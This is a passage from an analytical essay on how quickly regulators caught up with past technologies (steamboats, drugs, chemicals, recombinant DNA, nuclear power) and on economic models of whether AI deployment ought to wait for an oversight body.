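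Langlois and colleagues found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect, although the death rate also fell after it. Boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s as builders improved pumps, gauges and iron. The 1852 law reduced explosions beyond that trend. Langlois and colleagues estimate that without it there would have been 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles in 1853, compared with an actual 0.22. For 1860 the figures were 0.37 and 0.22. If these estimates are right, the inspectors mostly brought forward improvements that would have come anyway, so they would have saved more lives by starting earlier.

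In 1840, a Senate committee recommended many of the technical rules in the 1852 steamboat law, so lack of knowledge does not explain the last twelve years of delay. From 1841 to 1852, steamboat explosions killed about 1,440 people on the western rivers alone.

Regulators could also fall behind again after catching up. In 1904 about a thousand people died when the excursion steamer *General Slocum* burned in New York. According to the order for a wider investigation, reproduced by the U.S. Coast Guard, the head of the inspection service could hardly supervise its local offices directly.

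### Drug law from 1906 to 1962

Congress passed a food and drug law in 1906 after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed filthy conditions in meat-packing plants. The law made it an offence to adulterate or falsely label either food or drugs. By the 1930s the FDA wanted more power. It exhibited dangerous products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic that slowly killed its users and an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. A bill to replace the 1906 law was stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

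In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law did not require anyone to test the product. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that the company had broken the law only by calling it an elixir, a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol.

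President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, though an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the law to keep the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for more evidence. Thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Australia. Congress responded in October 1962 by requiring companies to show that drugs were effective as well as safe.

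The FDA got this power too late for the victims of the elixir, but more than twenty years before thalidomide. An institution that responds too late to one product can therefore still be ready for later ones, if its mandate covers products that do not exist yet. However, requiring approval also delays useful drugs.

### Chemicals and grandfathering

Congress began debating a law on industrial chemicals in 1971. Industry and environmental groups both opposed the bill, and a long stalemate followed, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The compromise of 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act, required the EPA to list every chemical already in commerce. Companies had to notify the agency before making a chemical that was not on the list. But the law did not require the EPA to review the roughly 62,000 chemicals already on it.

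This is called grandfathering, which means exempting what is already in use from later rules. The EPA had some authority over the older chemicals, but it was hard to use. To make a company test one, the agency usually needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous, and often only the test could provide that evidence. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem for AI models that companies use internally.

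The EPA also had to show that any restriction was the least burdensome one that would give enough protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, and the agency never again attempted a comprehensive ban under the original law. In UCSF's *EPA's failure to properly implement TSCA puts lives at risk*, critics of the agency write that it regulated less than 1% of existing chemicals in 40 years. According to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, most of the agency's work under the law went into reviewing new chemicals.

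Grandfathering can also keep an old product in use after a better one appears. Suppose an old solvent sells for $100 a drum. A safer one costs $98 to make, but testing and review add $5, so it sells for $103. Buyers stay with the old solvent, although the new one would be cheaper if neither or both had to bear the cost of review. The old solvent's makers then have a reason to defend the exemption, much as Hellman's early winners defended half-finished reforms.

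When a new law exempts existing products, the damage lasts until those products fall out of use. The average steamboat on the western rivers was little more than three years old, so even a law that exempted every existing boat would soon have covered most of the fleet. A chemical formula doesn't wear out, so companies can keep making the chemical for as long as customers want it. Released AI model weights don't wear out either, though better models may make them obsolete.

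The 1852 steamboat law avoided this problem by covering passenger boats already in service. Congress let inspectors give an owner 90 days to comply if the owner had not caused the faults. Lawmakers can therefore apply late rules to old products, but owners then have more to lose and more reason to resist.

Congress reformed the chemicals law in June 2016. The reform required the EPA to judge a chemical's risks without weighing costs, set enforceable deadlines for its reviews, and gave it fees from industry. But the agency began with only ten existing chemicals, while GAO, Congress's audit office, counted more than 40,000 in active use in 2019. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future supports the reform in *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*, but expected slow progress when it updated the guide in March 2026. Many of these chemicals may be harmless, but after 50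 years the EPA has not reviewed enough of them to know which ones are.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists restricted their own research on recombinant DNA before the government did. They had learned to join genes from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria altered this way might spread disease. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called in the journal *Science* for a pause on certain experiments. Every laboratory observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should go on under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

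Recombinant DNA research had an overseer about two years after the pause on experiments began, before the technology was widely used. Scientists followed the NIH guidelines largely because the federal government funded most of this research, and anyone who broke them could lose that funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested the technique on two patients abroad without permission. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and made it harder for him to win new ones for three years.

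Few laboratories could do the work, so colleagues would probably have noticed a breach. Companies also had little to lose from a delay, because nobody was selling a product yet. But commercial interest was already growing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, and Genentech started in 1976. Firms later submitted plans to the NIH committee voluntarily, but the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

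Threatening research grants would have been a weaker way to enforce the pause twenty years later. Industry spending on American health research tripled from $6.2 billion in 1986 to $18.6 billion in 1995, overtaking federal spending. Private companies also pay for most frontier AI, so a government could not enforce a similar pause with that threat alone.

Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that officials relaxed the rules as laboratory experience accumulated and the feared dangers failed to appear. This took longer than necessary because the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for revising them, so any proposal to relax them could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that the NIH was too slow. Officials then relaxed the rules quickly in the early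 1980s, and by about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, estimates that all this delayed research by two or three years at most. He gives the figure in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time. Neither man was a neutral observer, but Fredrickson also criticizes the early rules for restricting experiments so tightly that scientists found it harder to learn how large the risks were. A government that holds back a technology until it understands the dangers may have the same problem, unless it allows some controlled use in the meantime.

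### What sets off catching up

Scholars commonly explain new regulators by pointing to a disaster, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007). This explanation can miss earlier disasters that changed little, because the one just before a law is easier to remember. For example, newspapers and officials recorded 273 steamboat deaths between 1825 and 1830, but Congress passed no safety law until 1838.

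Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that crises speed up the use of existing oversight mechanisms but rarely create new ones. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers, and the pandemic produced few lasting international mechanisms.

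These are only a few cases, chosen because they differ, and Chatham House focuses mainly on agreements between countries. Still, the history of American drug law fits its finding well. When the elixir killed people in 1937, the United States already had a 31-year-old regulator and a bill that had been in Congress for years, and the new law followed within months.

Steamboats fit the pattern less well. The Senate had already passed a bill when the *Moselle* exploded in 1838, so Congress could act quickly. But it had no agency to give the work to, so it relied on judges and part-time inspectors. In 1852 Congress created an inspection service almost from nothing, although it had the 1840 recommendations and 14 years of experience with a bad law. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia entry, says that boiler explosions had killed more than 700 people in the preceding eight months. That number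 looks too high for boilers alone, since the data from Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852.

How quickly regulators act may depend as much on how people die as on how many die. For much of the twentieth century, cars killed people at roughly the same rate per mile as steamboat boilers had, though the two measures are not fully comparable. But a single boiler explosion could kill a hundred people, while most car crashes killed one or two, and cars went longer without a national regulator. A technology that does harm gradually, as many chemicals do, may never cause a disaster shocking enough to get a stalled bill passed.

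Chatham House advises preparing laws and agreements in advance. For example, the United States had drafted an amendment to the ozone layer treaty years before countries agreed in 2016 to phase down certain refrigerant gases. A government that will not delay deployment could set up a small agency with legal access to information and have a bill ready to enlarge the agency if a crisis occurs. The risk is that the crisis comes too late, or does harm that no later law can repair.

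### The missing cases

The longest catch-up times in the table average about 64 years. If we count the 1906 drug law and the 1976 chemicals law as granting real power, the average falls to about 46. Neither average is a forecast for AI, because four American technologies picked for their well-known regulators are not a representative sample.

The table leaves out technologies that never needed a special regulator, such as typewriters and sewing machines. Courts could deal with the occasional injury under general liability law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Including such technologies would not shorten the delays in the table, but it would show how often a government can safely do without a specialised body.

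The average also leaves out dangerous technologies that waited even longer for a regulator or never got one, so it makes catching up look faster and more certain than it was. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that the United States inspected boilers on ships but had almost no effective supervision of those on land, which outnumbered them by hundreds to one. American boilers were still exploding about once a day in 1897. In Britain, land boilers killed many people and never came under regular state inspection, according to Bartrip's *State and the Steamboiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (1980).

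The steamboat case also suggests that liability law is too weak to replace a regulator when the companies at fault can't pay damages. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, which should have made it easier for victims to win damages. Few sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay, and by 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions. Liability law is also weak for chemicals, because a victim may fall ill decades after exposure and be unable to prove which product was responsible.

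## What does building the regulator first cost?

Waiting for a regulator can cause deaths by delaying useful products, though steamboat passengers also died while Congress put off creating an inspectorate. An early regulator may push a young industry in the wrong direction, or write rules before anyone knows what the dangers are. A government may also wait for years and end up with an agency that exists only on paper.

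### Delay

The best-known estimates of the cost of delay come from American drug approval. The 1962 law that required proof of effectiveness also made companies submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas report in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the FDA's average approval time for new drugs rose from about 7 months in 1962 to about 27 months after 1967, though they call these data crude.

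In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from the change. He worked out how the number of new drugs had followed demand for medicines between 1948 and 1962. He used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and treated the whole shortfall as the law's effect. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that Peltzman estimated the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

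The shortfall would do no harm if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors had been wasting money on such drugs. If companies had misled them, demand for a drug should have fallen as doctors learned from experience. He compared demand soon after a drug's launch with demand four years later and found little difference. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, gives his annual estimates for consumers:

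- a gain of about $100 million from buying fewer ineffective drugs
- a loss of $300–400 million from having fewer new drugs and less information about them
- a loss of about $50 million from weaker competition

The net loss was therefore $250–350 million a year, which Peltzman compared to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He was less sure about safety, because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent. He tentatively concluded that the law had brought no significant safety benefit so far, and that patients would probably be better off accepting more risk for faster access to major advances.

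Peltzman assumed in his prediction that nothing else had changed in 1962. But researchers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the law. British companies worked with the same science and had been through the same scare, but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971.

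Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per million dollars of research fell about sixfold in the United States, from 0.232 to 0.039, and nearly threefold in Britain, from 0.408 to 0.144. If the British decline reflects every cause except American regulation, the American law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug. The full analysis gave a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The true effect could be larger, because Britain also tightened its safety rules in 1963. But the British data begin only two years before the American law, which is a weak basis for comparison.

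The FDA told a Senate committee in 1973 that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady, and that Americans had access to every drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman points out that the second claim was nearly circular, because the FDA treated a drug as safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standard. The pharmacologist William Wardell then compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain one by one. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by being more cautious. In 1974, the head of the FDA's drug bureau withdrew the earlier claim.

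This slower arrival of new medicines became known as the drug lag. The law was only one of its causes. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and several of its staff blamed one sceptical official who could block approvals.

Even a list of missing drugs can mislead. Practolol, one of the drugs in dispute, was a British heart medicine that suited some asthma patients who could not take the American alternative. Doctors later found that it could seriously damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. A count made in 1973 would have recorded practolol as a loss to American patients, although they were better off without it.

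The FDA already existed in 1962, so all these figures measure the effects of making an existing pre-deployment review stricter. A government that holds back a whole technology until a regulator is working adds a separate delay at the start, and each product may still need review after that.

### Faster reviews

Later evidence suggests that much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. From 1992 drug companies paid the FDA fees, and the agency had to meet performance goals in return. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the fee laws.

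*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the harm at no more than about 56,000 life-years, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Separately, Philipson and Sun estimated a gain of $18–31 billion, against a safety cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion. Counting only withdrawn drugs could miss harm from drugs that stayed on sale, but the gap is wide enough to allow for some error.

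Fees do not always speed up approval, as generic drugs show. Generics are copies of medicines that patients have already used for years, so delaying them gives little protection. A 1984 law required the FDA to decide on them within 180 days but included no way to enforce the deadline. Congress introduced fees for generics in 2012, but the median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan found that approvals increased from 54 a month to 73 after a new commissioner took over in 2017 and gave priority to drugs with little competition.

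### Why victims of delay are hard to see

When a drug injures someone, there is an identifiable patient, a doctor who prescribed the drug and often a company to sue. When someone dies because a useful drug is still under review, the records list only the disease as the cause. It is even harder to identify the people who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed.

This made Peltzman's case hard to argue in public. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged him to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, would not name one and pointed out that his estimate also covered drugs that companies had never developed. Nelson replied that Peltzman had no case.

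Regulators notice that they get into more trouble for approving bad products than for delaying good ones. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count. An official who approves a dangerous drug may have to explain the decision on television, but will probably never meet the people who needed a good drug that was delayed.

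This bias can also lead to too little caution. Seidman gives the example of mining, where people will spend almost anything to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer. Politicians may likewise regulate slow-acting chemicals too little, because the victims are as hard to identify as the miners whom safer mines would save.

### A regulator with two jobs

Civil nuclear power had a regulator before it had an industry. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run what was then a government monopoly. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. The AEC also kept making nuclear weapons.

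*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how promoting nuclear power came to take priority. In January 1956, a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor, later called Fermi 1, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld the report from its congressional oversight committee and the governor of Michigan.

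The AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. In August the commissioners approved the permit three to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966 after a blockage in the cooling system, though nobody was hurt.

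The AEC helped to create the industry rather than stifle it. It paid for research and lent companies nuclear fuel without charging for its use for seven years. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, and in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public insurance. A manager at General Electric had warned that without it, the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago.

After the Fermi dispute, congressional staff considered moving regulation to a separate agency but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Building oversight early raises the same difficulty. Most experts in a new technology want to develop it, so an organization that promotes the technology may find it easier to hire them than an independent regulator would.

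The AEC also fell behind the industry it had encouraged. Between 1965 and 1970, its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, but its regulatory staff by only about 50%. Utilities complained about delays, and critics said the rules were too weak. Congress split the AEC in a law that President Ford signed on 11 October 1974, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC says it owes its existence to widespread criticism of the AEC's conflict of interest.

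Nuclear power therefore had early oversight in only a limited sense. The AEC had a mandate, experts, access to information and the power to refuse a licence, but it also had a duty to promote the industry. It took more than 20 years for a regulator without that duty to be established.

### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Critics often say that nuclear regulation made power plants unaffordable, and costs did rise. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, where builders should have gained most from practice.

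Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary site buildings. A government cost database lists several causes, including a growing number of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and low morale among workers. These causes are hard to separate, because a new rule can force a builder to redo finished work, and a badly managed builder will take longer to do it.

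Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate them for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside after an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute the increase to three main causes:

| Cause | Approximate share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and inspectors interrupting or slowing the work | 30% |
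| Other declines in how efficiently crews worked | 40% |
| Research and redesign | 30% |

The redesign had several aims, one of which was to keep the reactor cool in an emergency without relying on operators. Counting all of it as a cost of regulation could put the regulatory share at about 60%, while counting only direct interference gives 30%. The researchers also had to use judgement to assign changes to causes. The containment building made up only 3–4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987, so its figures may not apply to the rest of the plant.

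Poor management clearly mattered too. In interviews from the period, construction workers said they could not work productively for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of problems such as missing tools, crowded work areas and clashes between crews.

Some of the regulatory cost may also have come from answering safety questions too late. The AEC let companies start building before it had settled all of them, so that the industry could grow quickly. Changing a half-built reactor costs much more than changing a drawing. Settling more of the requirements before construction might have meant a longer wait at the start but less rebuilding later.

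The Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* finds that recent reforms are making the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more efficient. But it warns that badly targeted changes could damage the agency's independence and public confidence, which it describes as essential for the nuclear industry's growth.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The AEC had to judge reactors that nobody had yet operated. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee which changes the technology will need. By the time the harm is clear, changing it is difficult and expensive.

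A technology becomes harder to change because other things adapt to it. For example, carmakers designed engines for leaded petrol, and refineries invested in producing it. Removing the lead then meant changing the engines and refineries too.

The Collingridge dilemma is a strong argument against writing detailed rules early, but a weaker one against creating the regulator early. A government that writes detailed rules too soon may ban something harmless or overlook the real danger, and companies will design their products around its mistake. A new regulator can instead start with powers to inspect, demand records, stop dangerous conduct and revise its own rules, then add detail as it learns. Collingridge similarly favored decisions that people could correct quickly and cheaply, because nobody can foresee every mistake.

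The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could tighten radiation limits for workers through its own regulations as scientific opinion changed, without asking Congress for a new law. In 1934 American experts recommended a limit of 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 0.6 in a six-day week. By 1948 they had halved it to 0.3 a week. They later cut it to an average of about 0.1 a week, in equivalent units, and the AEC put that limit into force in 1961.

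Reactors were much harder to correct. In the late 1960s, companies were designing plants of up to 1,000 megawatts but had only run plants of about 200 megawatts or less. Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt plant in New Jersey, was ordered in 1963 and began operating in 1969. In those six years, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors.

The safety of these plants depended heavily on emergency cooling. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested it on a model reactor core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power plant. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was not conclusive. But many large plants were already under construction, and the AEC tried to keep the tests quiet.

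A regulator that is built to learn needs some control over how fast companies expand. Otherwise they may commit to a design before the regulator has learned enough to judge it. But if the regulator can change its requirements at any time, investors will hesitate to pay for a plant meant to last 40 years.

### Learning from limited use

Regulators can learn more about a product by first allowing its use on a small scale. Wardell proposed releasing new drugs earlier, but only to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor the patients. In the 1970s, Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a similar stage called conditional release. Regulators would have seen how a drug performed in ordinary medical practice, and fewer people would have been exposed if it proved dangerous.

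But a limited release still needs supervision. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, but the law exempted experimental use, and the manufacturer still supplied tablets to about 20,000 patients through 1,200 doctors. Seidman reports that 624 of the patients were pregnant and that ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took the drug early in pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Because its use was so loosely controlled, the experiment exposed thousands of people to danger without producing careful evidence.

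### Institutions that exist on paper

A government that has promised to wait for a regulator will eventually have to announce that it has one. *Building State Capability* (2017), by the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, examines why so many public bodies look complete but cannot do their jobs. It calls the problem isomorphic mimicry. Some harmless snakes avoid predators because they have the colours of a venomous species. Similarly, an agency can win approval by copying the laws, job titles and organisation charts of a successful foreign one without acquiring its skills.

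This happens because outsiders can see an agency's form much more easily than its performance. A foreign donor can check whether a government has passed a law or opened an office, and may release money when it does. The agency's leaders then have little reason to change how their staff work, which is harder and riskier. Copying the form may even protect the agency from criticism, because the agency appears to follow international best practice.

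Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock also warn against giving a weak organisation too much to do too soon, which they call premature load bearing. If a new agency must apply demanding rules before its staff have the skill to do so, they may invent results or sell exemptions. These habits can continue even after the staff gain the skill they lacked.

A study of driving licences in Delhi shows what such a gate can look like. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2007) offered some applicants a bonus for getting a licence quickly. They were more likely to pay extra through private agents and get a licence without knowing how to drive. The city had a driving test, but the agents could help people avoid it.

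The risk is especially high for a regulator that has nothing to supervise, because outsiders can judge it only by its form. Its staff cannot compare their decisions with later outcomes, and good employees may leave for jobs with real work to do. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock think organisations gain capability by working on a specific problem, checking the results and trying again, which is difficult without real cases.

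A government can give regulators some practice before commercial use begins. The AEC's staff could study the government's own experimental reactors, and Poland's securities commission started with only nine listed companies. A new agency can also hire people with industry experience, as the steamboat inspectorate did. But small-scale practice may not prepare regulators for a much larger or more complex industry, as the AEC discovered when reactors grew.

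### What concurrent building would save

Building the regulator alongside AI capabilities removes the initial wait, but not the delay from reviewing each product. Once pre-deployment review begins, a slow or understaffed agency can hold up useful products as badly as the FDA did, regardless of when the agency was created.

Building the regulator while AI is being deployed also lets regulators learn from real users and accidents. They may learn little unless they have access to the companies' records from the start. Meanwhile, customers and investors come to depend on the technology, so each year of use makes it harder to act on what the regulators find.

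Creating the regulator later does not clearly reduce the risk that it will distort the industry. The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict came from its mandate to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and a government could give the same double mandate to an agency created after sales began. A late regulator may also force companies to rebuild finished products. To avoid these problems, the government has to separate regulation from promotion and settle the most expensive design requirements early.

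If AI is deployed before the regulator is built, real cases make it easier for the new agency to gain skill, and its failures are easier to see. But companies that can already sell have less reason to want the agency to succeed, and may prefer one that exists in law but doesn't function. Companies that can't sell anything until the agency works will press the government to fund and finish it, though they may also press for low standards.

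## When is waiting for oversight worth its cost?

Waiting for oversight delays a technology's benefits by years, while deploying without it allows years of avoidable harm. Suppose a new technology brings benefits of *b* a year and expected harm of *H* a year. Oversight removes a share *e* of the harm, so supervised use is worth *b* − (1 − *e*)*H* a year. Building the oversight institution takes *T* years if deployment waits and *T′* years if deployment goes first.

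Ideally, supervised use would begin at once. Compared with that, a government that waits loses *T* years of supervised use. A government that deploys at once suffers *T′* years of the harm that oversight would have prevented, which is *eH* a year. Waiting is therefore better when:

*T* × (*b* − (1 − *e*)*H*) < *T′* × *e* × *H*

Suppose *b* is 100, *H* is 40, *e* is 0.75 and *T* is 3 years. Supervised use is worth 90 a year, so waiting forgoes 270. Unsupervised use loses 30 a year compared with supervised use, so waiting is better only if oversight would take more than 9 years to arrive after deployment. If *H* is 200, supervised use is worth only 50 a year, so waiting forgoes 150. Each year of unsupervised use also loses 150, so the threshold falls to 1 year.

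If the overseer takes equally long to build either way, *T′* equals *T* and the condition becomes *b* < *H*. Waiting is then better than concurrent building only if unsupervised use does more harm than good. If unsupervised use is beneficial overall, waiting can still be right, but only if early deployment delays oversight, for example because those who gain from it early resist oversight. American regulators took decades to catch up with steamboats and chemicals, far longer than 9 years, but we can't infer from this how long they would have taken if sales had been on hold.

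If deploying first means that oversight never arrives, *T′* is the technology's useful life. With the first set of numbers, a three-year wait would be worthwhile for a technology that people use for 20 years, but not for one that is obsolete after five.

### Harm that nobody can repair

In the example so far, harm is a yearly loss that later benefits can make up for. Suppose each unsupervised year also brings a 1% chance of a disaster that ends the benefits for good. If supervised use would have been worth 90 a year for another 50 years, the disaster destroys 4,500 of value, so a 1% chance of it adds an expected loss of 45 a year. If oversight would remove this risk, the loss from each unsupervised year rises from 30 to 75, and the threshold falls from 9 years to 3.6.

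A small risk of permanent loss can matter more than the harm people see every year. It is also harder to measure, because several years without a disaster are likely even if the risk is real. With a 1% yearly risk, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one.

### Small trials

A government can also allow limited use while it builds the overseer. When *H* is 200, full unsupervised use loses 100 a year, so a trial at 5% of full scale would lose 5 a year. If the overseer learned enough from the trial to be ready in two years instead of three, the trial would lose 10 in total, and supervised use, worth 50 a year, would start a year earlier.

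Starting with a small trial works only if the harm shrinks with the scale of use. A trial of an AI tutor in 5% of schools probably does about 5% of the damage. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one careless trial partner might cause the whole disaster.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers wild land that a developer could convert but nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more about what the wild land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra benefit, which economists call option value.

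For example, suppose that developing a valley brings 50 a decade. Leaving it wild brings 40 in the first decade and either 10 or 80 in the second, with equal chances, and people will find out which after ten years. The possible plans have these average values over the two decades:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Develop now | 100 |
| Leave it wild for ten years, then develop whatever people learn | 90 |
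| Leave it wild for ten years, then decide | 105 |

The option value is 15, the difference between the last two plans, and here it is enough to make waiting the best choice. Waiting is best only if both conditions hold. If no information were coming, developing at once would be worth 100 and waiting only 90. If people could restore the valley for free, they could develop it now and reverse the decision later if necessary, which would be worth 115.

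This argument assumes that information arrives with time alone, so *T* and *T′* don't appear in it. A government waiting for AI oversight, however, needs somebody to gather the information and act on it. *Radical Optionality* uses similar reasoning to argue that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Building that capacity keeps later choices open, but it doesn't by itself require holding back deployment.

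### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as AI, that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Some industries that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one gives people more reason to think it isn't.

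In the main example, the chance that the technology will cause a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance therefore falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Half of the industries that use the technology cannot abandon it after a disaster.

The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then gradually in the others. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8%.

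In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and fast growth puts so much of the benefit in the distant future that a short delay loses little of it. If the damage would be small compared with what the technology produces, the result reverses, and faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices little benefit. At the lower growth rate, the new technology is only about 27% better after 40 years. Delaying a technology that was already much better would sacrifice more.

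Acemoglu and Lensman find that private firms adopt too early, because other people bear part of the damage. One remedy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date and let firms in other industries choose freely. They prove that if firms ignore part of the harm in every industry, some rule of this kind does better than leaving them alone. But before the government can apply the rule, it needs officials competent enough to identify the most dangerous industries.

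### If only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on this assumption. In his two-period model, harm comes to light only through real use, and wider use makes the government more likely to notice it.

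Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period, with a 50% chance that it also does damage of 25. Using it fully in the first period loses 2.5 on average. But full use reveals whether the damage is real, and the government can then withdraw the AI if it is. The second period has a 50% chance of bringing a safe benefit of 10, which adds 5 on average. Trying the AI is therefore worth 2.5 on average over the two periods.

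If the government cannot withdraw AI, full use at the start loses 2.5 in both periods. A partial start may still make sense when the odds are slightly better. With a 42% chance of damage, AI would not be worth using if there were nothing to learn, but because there is, the best plan is to start at about 46% of full use. With a 30% chance, full use would be worthwhile even if there were nothing to learn, and the prospect of learning is a reason to start lower, at about 78%.

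Gans compares these cases with what he calls lab learning, where tests can reveal the harm before anyone uses the product. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the amount of AI the government should allow at first.

| How people learn | Use is reversible | Use is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | More | Less if AI looks beneficial, but sometimes more if it looks harmful |
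| In the lab | No change | Less if AI looks beneficial, no change if it looks harmful |

Lab tests work well for products such as medicines and building materials, but they are less reliable when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. A short test of an AI tutor, for instance, may not show whether students will eventually stop doing their own work.

But Gans assumes a government that notices the harm and can respond to it, so his model supports early use under a working overseer better than it supports deploying AI before oversight exists. Without close supervision, early use may do harm and teach little, as the experimental use of thalidomide did. Gans also suggests investing early in the ability to respond, for example through licensed private regulators, and compares this to insurance. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he calls for small-scale experiments, similar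 to the conditional release once proposed for new drugs.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

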